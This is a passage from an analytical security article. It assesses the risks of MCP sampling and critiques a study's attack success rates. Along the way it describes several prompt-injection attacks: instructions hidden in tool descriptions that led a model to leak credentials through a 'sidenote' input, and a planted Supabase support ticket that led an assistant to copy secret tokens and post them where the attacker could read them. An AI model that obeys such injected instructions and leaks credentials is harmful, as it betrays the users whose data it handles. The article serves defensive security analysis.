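Maloyan and Namiot report that sampling attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% against GPT-4o and 72.1% against Llama 3.1 70B. For the same models, in that order, servers extracted sensitive context at rates of 42.1%, 53.8% and 61.2%, and attacks persisted across sessions at rates of 31.7%, 38.2% and 44.6%.

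The last two sets of figures would go well beyond Unit 42's findings, but Maloyan and Namiot don't explain how they measured either outcome. An attack can persist across sessions only if it saves its instruction somewhere outside the conversation, and they don't say where.

### Problems with the study

The 67.2% figure is not the chance that an attack would succeed against a real user. Maloyan and Namiot do not name the host they used in these tests or say whether anybody had to approve the sampling requests. If their client sent every request straight to the model, they measured how often a model obeys a hostile prompt. A Visual Studio user could refuse the request before it reached the model.

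The paper names three products in a separate check of how hosts display sampling messages. According to the paper, Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and the coding assistant Continue 0.9 show no visible difference between a server's sampling message and the user's own words. But the May 2026 client list doesn't show sampling support for any of the three. That list is newer than the versions in the study, so it doesn't establish what those versions supported. A user was still requesting sampling on Cursor's forum after VS Code had added it in June 2025, which suggests that Cursor lacked it. If the three products didn't support sampling, they had no sampling messages to label, and the check isn't evidence about their safety.

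The paper also misstates which side declares support for sampling. Under the specification, the client does, but the paper's sample message shows a server declaring sampling as one of its own capabilities. The paper also describes an attack in which a server declares only resources and later begins to send sampling requests. If the client supports sampling, that server is not exceeding anything it declared. The error undermines this attack, but the paper's main criticism of sampling still holds, because servers can label their own text "user".

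All three models date from 2024 and were already old when the paper appeared. It's hard to guess how newer models would do, because their resistance varies greatly by type of attack. In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried 17 kinds of attack, generally 15 times each, on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and on Cursor. Claude Desktop refused every blunt request to ignore a tool's description and reveal a credential, but malicious instructions inside tool descriptions worked every time on all three platforms.

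The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other two models could also be due to chance, because the number of sampling scenarios may be small. Maloyan and Namiot's 137 new scenarios cover both sampling and attacks across servers, and the paper doesn't give the split. If half tested sampling, each model's success rate would be based on about 68 scenarios, and a rate of 67% would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points.

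The paper's headline claim, that MCP raises attack success by 23–41%, is also imprecise. The figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the paper's result for resources, an increase of 16.6 points. The claim doesn't apply to sampling, because the sampling attacks had no equivalent without MCP.

Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, which gives servers signed certificates, authenticates each message and labels sampling requests with the server they came from. In their tests, it cut the success rate of sampling attacks from 67.2% to 11.3%. They acknowledge that their measurements assume users read authorization prompts carefully, and that a properly certified server can still send malicious content. AttestMCP would therefore identify the publisher of Unit 42's code summarizer without showing whether the tool was malicious.

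### Four problems that do not require sampling

An attacker who wants to harm MCP users has other options, and most of them work on far more products.

| Problem | What the attacker must control | Needs sampling? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling abuse | A server the user has connected | Yes | Unit 42's three attacks (laboratory) |
| Instructions in tool descriptions | A server the user has connected | No | Credentials hidden in an approval dialog (laboratory) |
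| Instructions in tool results or fetched data | Some text that the model will read | No | Supabase support ticket (researchers' demonstration) |
| Malicious or altered packages | A package that users install | No | postmark-mcp (real package) |
| Software flaws in servers | Often only some input to the server | No | Asana data exposure (real users affected) |

Tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool description, is the attack most comparable to sampling abuse. Both require a malicious server, but the model reads tool descriptions on any host that supports tools. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the seven clients tested did not check descriptions for malicious instructions. In one demonstration, the model put stolen credentials into an extra tool input called "sidenote".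 The approval dialog included this input, but the user had to scroll sideways to see it. An approval step for sampling could fail in the same way if the dialog cut off a long prompt.

Some evidence suggests that tool poisoning occurs outside the laboratory. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 open-source servers that found it in 5.5% of them, or about 104. The survey counted suspicious servers but did not measure how many people they had harmed.

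An attacker who plants instructions in data doesn't need a malicious server. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving the database service Supabase. An attacker submits a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI assistant. When a developer later asks the assistant in Cursor to show the latest ticket, the assistant reads the instructions, uses its unrestricted database access to copy a table of secret tokens, and posts the contents in the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

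Gaire and colleagues present this as a real incident, but the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from an industry group with contributors from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, describes it as a demonstration by researchers. It is safer to treat it as a demonstration, since neither account names a victim. The attack is still more worrying than Unit 42's in one respect, because anyone who can submit a support ticket could attempt it.

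In a similar test, Yang and colleagues put malicious instructions in a text file and asked the assistant to process it. The attack succeeded in 33.3% of attempts on Claude Desktop, 26.7% on Cursor and none with GPT-4.1. These rates make the products look safer than they were, because most of the failures came from file path errors and GPT-4.1 did not refuse any attempts.

Hostile servers often reach users through malicious packages. An attacker can publish a package under a name that resembles a trusted one, or take over a package that people already use. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through MCP, had begun secretly sending its author a copy of every message. The package's own code did this, so the attacker didn't need to manipulate a model or rely on a host that supported sampling.

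Hosts offer little protection against impostor tools. When Yang and colleagues gave a malicious tool nearly the same name as a legitimate one, all three platforms chose the malicious tool every time. In the same study, attacks in which a trusted tool turned malicious in an update succeeded in 73.3% of attempts with GPT-4.1 and 93.3% with the other two. Controls on packages would also help against sampling abuse, because they could keep the malicious server off the user's computer.

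Ordinary software flaws can cause harm even if nobody intends it. In May 2025, a flaw in an MCP server from the work-management company Asana let data cross between customers and affected up to 1,000 organizations, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. The Coalition also reports a flaw in the AI Engine plugin for WordPress that affected more than 100,000 sites and could give attackers higher privileges. That number appears to count sites that ran the plugin rather than sites that attackers broke into.

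Estimates of how common such flaws are vary widely. The survey that Huang and colleagues cite found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers. Gaire and colleagues cite tests by the security firm Equixly in which more than 43% of servers ran system commands unsafely. The samples and methods differed, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for all MCP servers.

Flaws in clients can also give a malicious server much more power than sampling does. Yang and colleagues used a vulnerable version of mcp-remote, a real MCP client, that let a malicious server run any operating-system command on the user's machine. *When MCP Servers Attack* describes a related method, in which the server sends a file designed to exploit a flaw in the software that opens it.

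### Where threat lists place sampling

Most published lists of MCP threats give sampling little or no space. The Coalition approved its paper on January 8, 2026, a month after Unit 42's report. The paper lists 34 threats and classifies 7 of them as specific to MCP. Sampling is not one of the 34 and appears only in the entry on prompt injection, as one way to send malicious instructions directly to a model.

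The Coalition's list still covers most of what Unit 42 demonstrated. The planted pirate instruction is a form of prompt injection, and the hidden file write fits an entry on risky actions that the user did not authorize. Token theft is closest to "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's costs. But the main thing sampling adds is that the attacker keeps the model's output, and that entry doesn't cover this.

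Gaire and colleagues list eight categories of security threat, none of them for sampling. They studied only resources, prompt templates and tools, which servers provide, whereas clients provide sampling. Yang and colleagues describe sampling as an MCP feature, but none of their 17 attacks uses it. Two of their three platforms, Claude Desktop and Cursor, may not have supported it. Huang and colleagues list 57 threats, none of them named after sampling, and give tool poisoning a severity score of 46.5 out of 50. The representative attacks on servers and hosts in *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) don't include sampling either.

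Maloyan and Namiot are the main exception. They name sampling as one of three fundamental weaknesses in MCP, alongside unverified claims about what servers can do and the lack of isolation between servers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same three, but it adds little independent support because the testing software it describes generates malicious tool responses, not sampling requests.

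The omissions are weak evidence that sampling is safe. Researchers tend to test popular products, and few of those support sampling. Some lists also group attacks by their effect, so they count a sampling attack under a broader category such as prompt injection. That grouping is mostly reasonable for a security team, but a team that follows it could forget to limit how many tokens each server uses.

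### Evidence of real sampling attacks

The Coalition cites the Asana, WordPress and Supabase cases as examples of significant MCP security incidents but does not link any of them to sampling. Neither Unit 42 nor Maloyan and Namiot report a sampling attack on a real victim.

Some attacks could have gone unnoticed, because token theft costs each victim little and leaves few traces on a host that doesn't log sampling requests.

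Attackers also have a good reason to choose other methods, because a malicious server on somebody's computer can often steal passwords or files, which are probably worth more than a little free model output. Sampling would be more attractive to an attacker whose server runs remotely and has thousands of users, since that server can't read their files but can still send prompts to their models. That opportunity is likely to shrink as developers move away from sampling, which is now deprecated.
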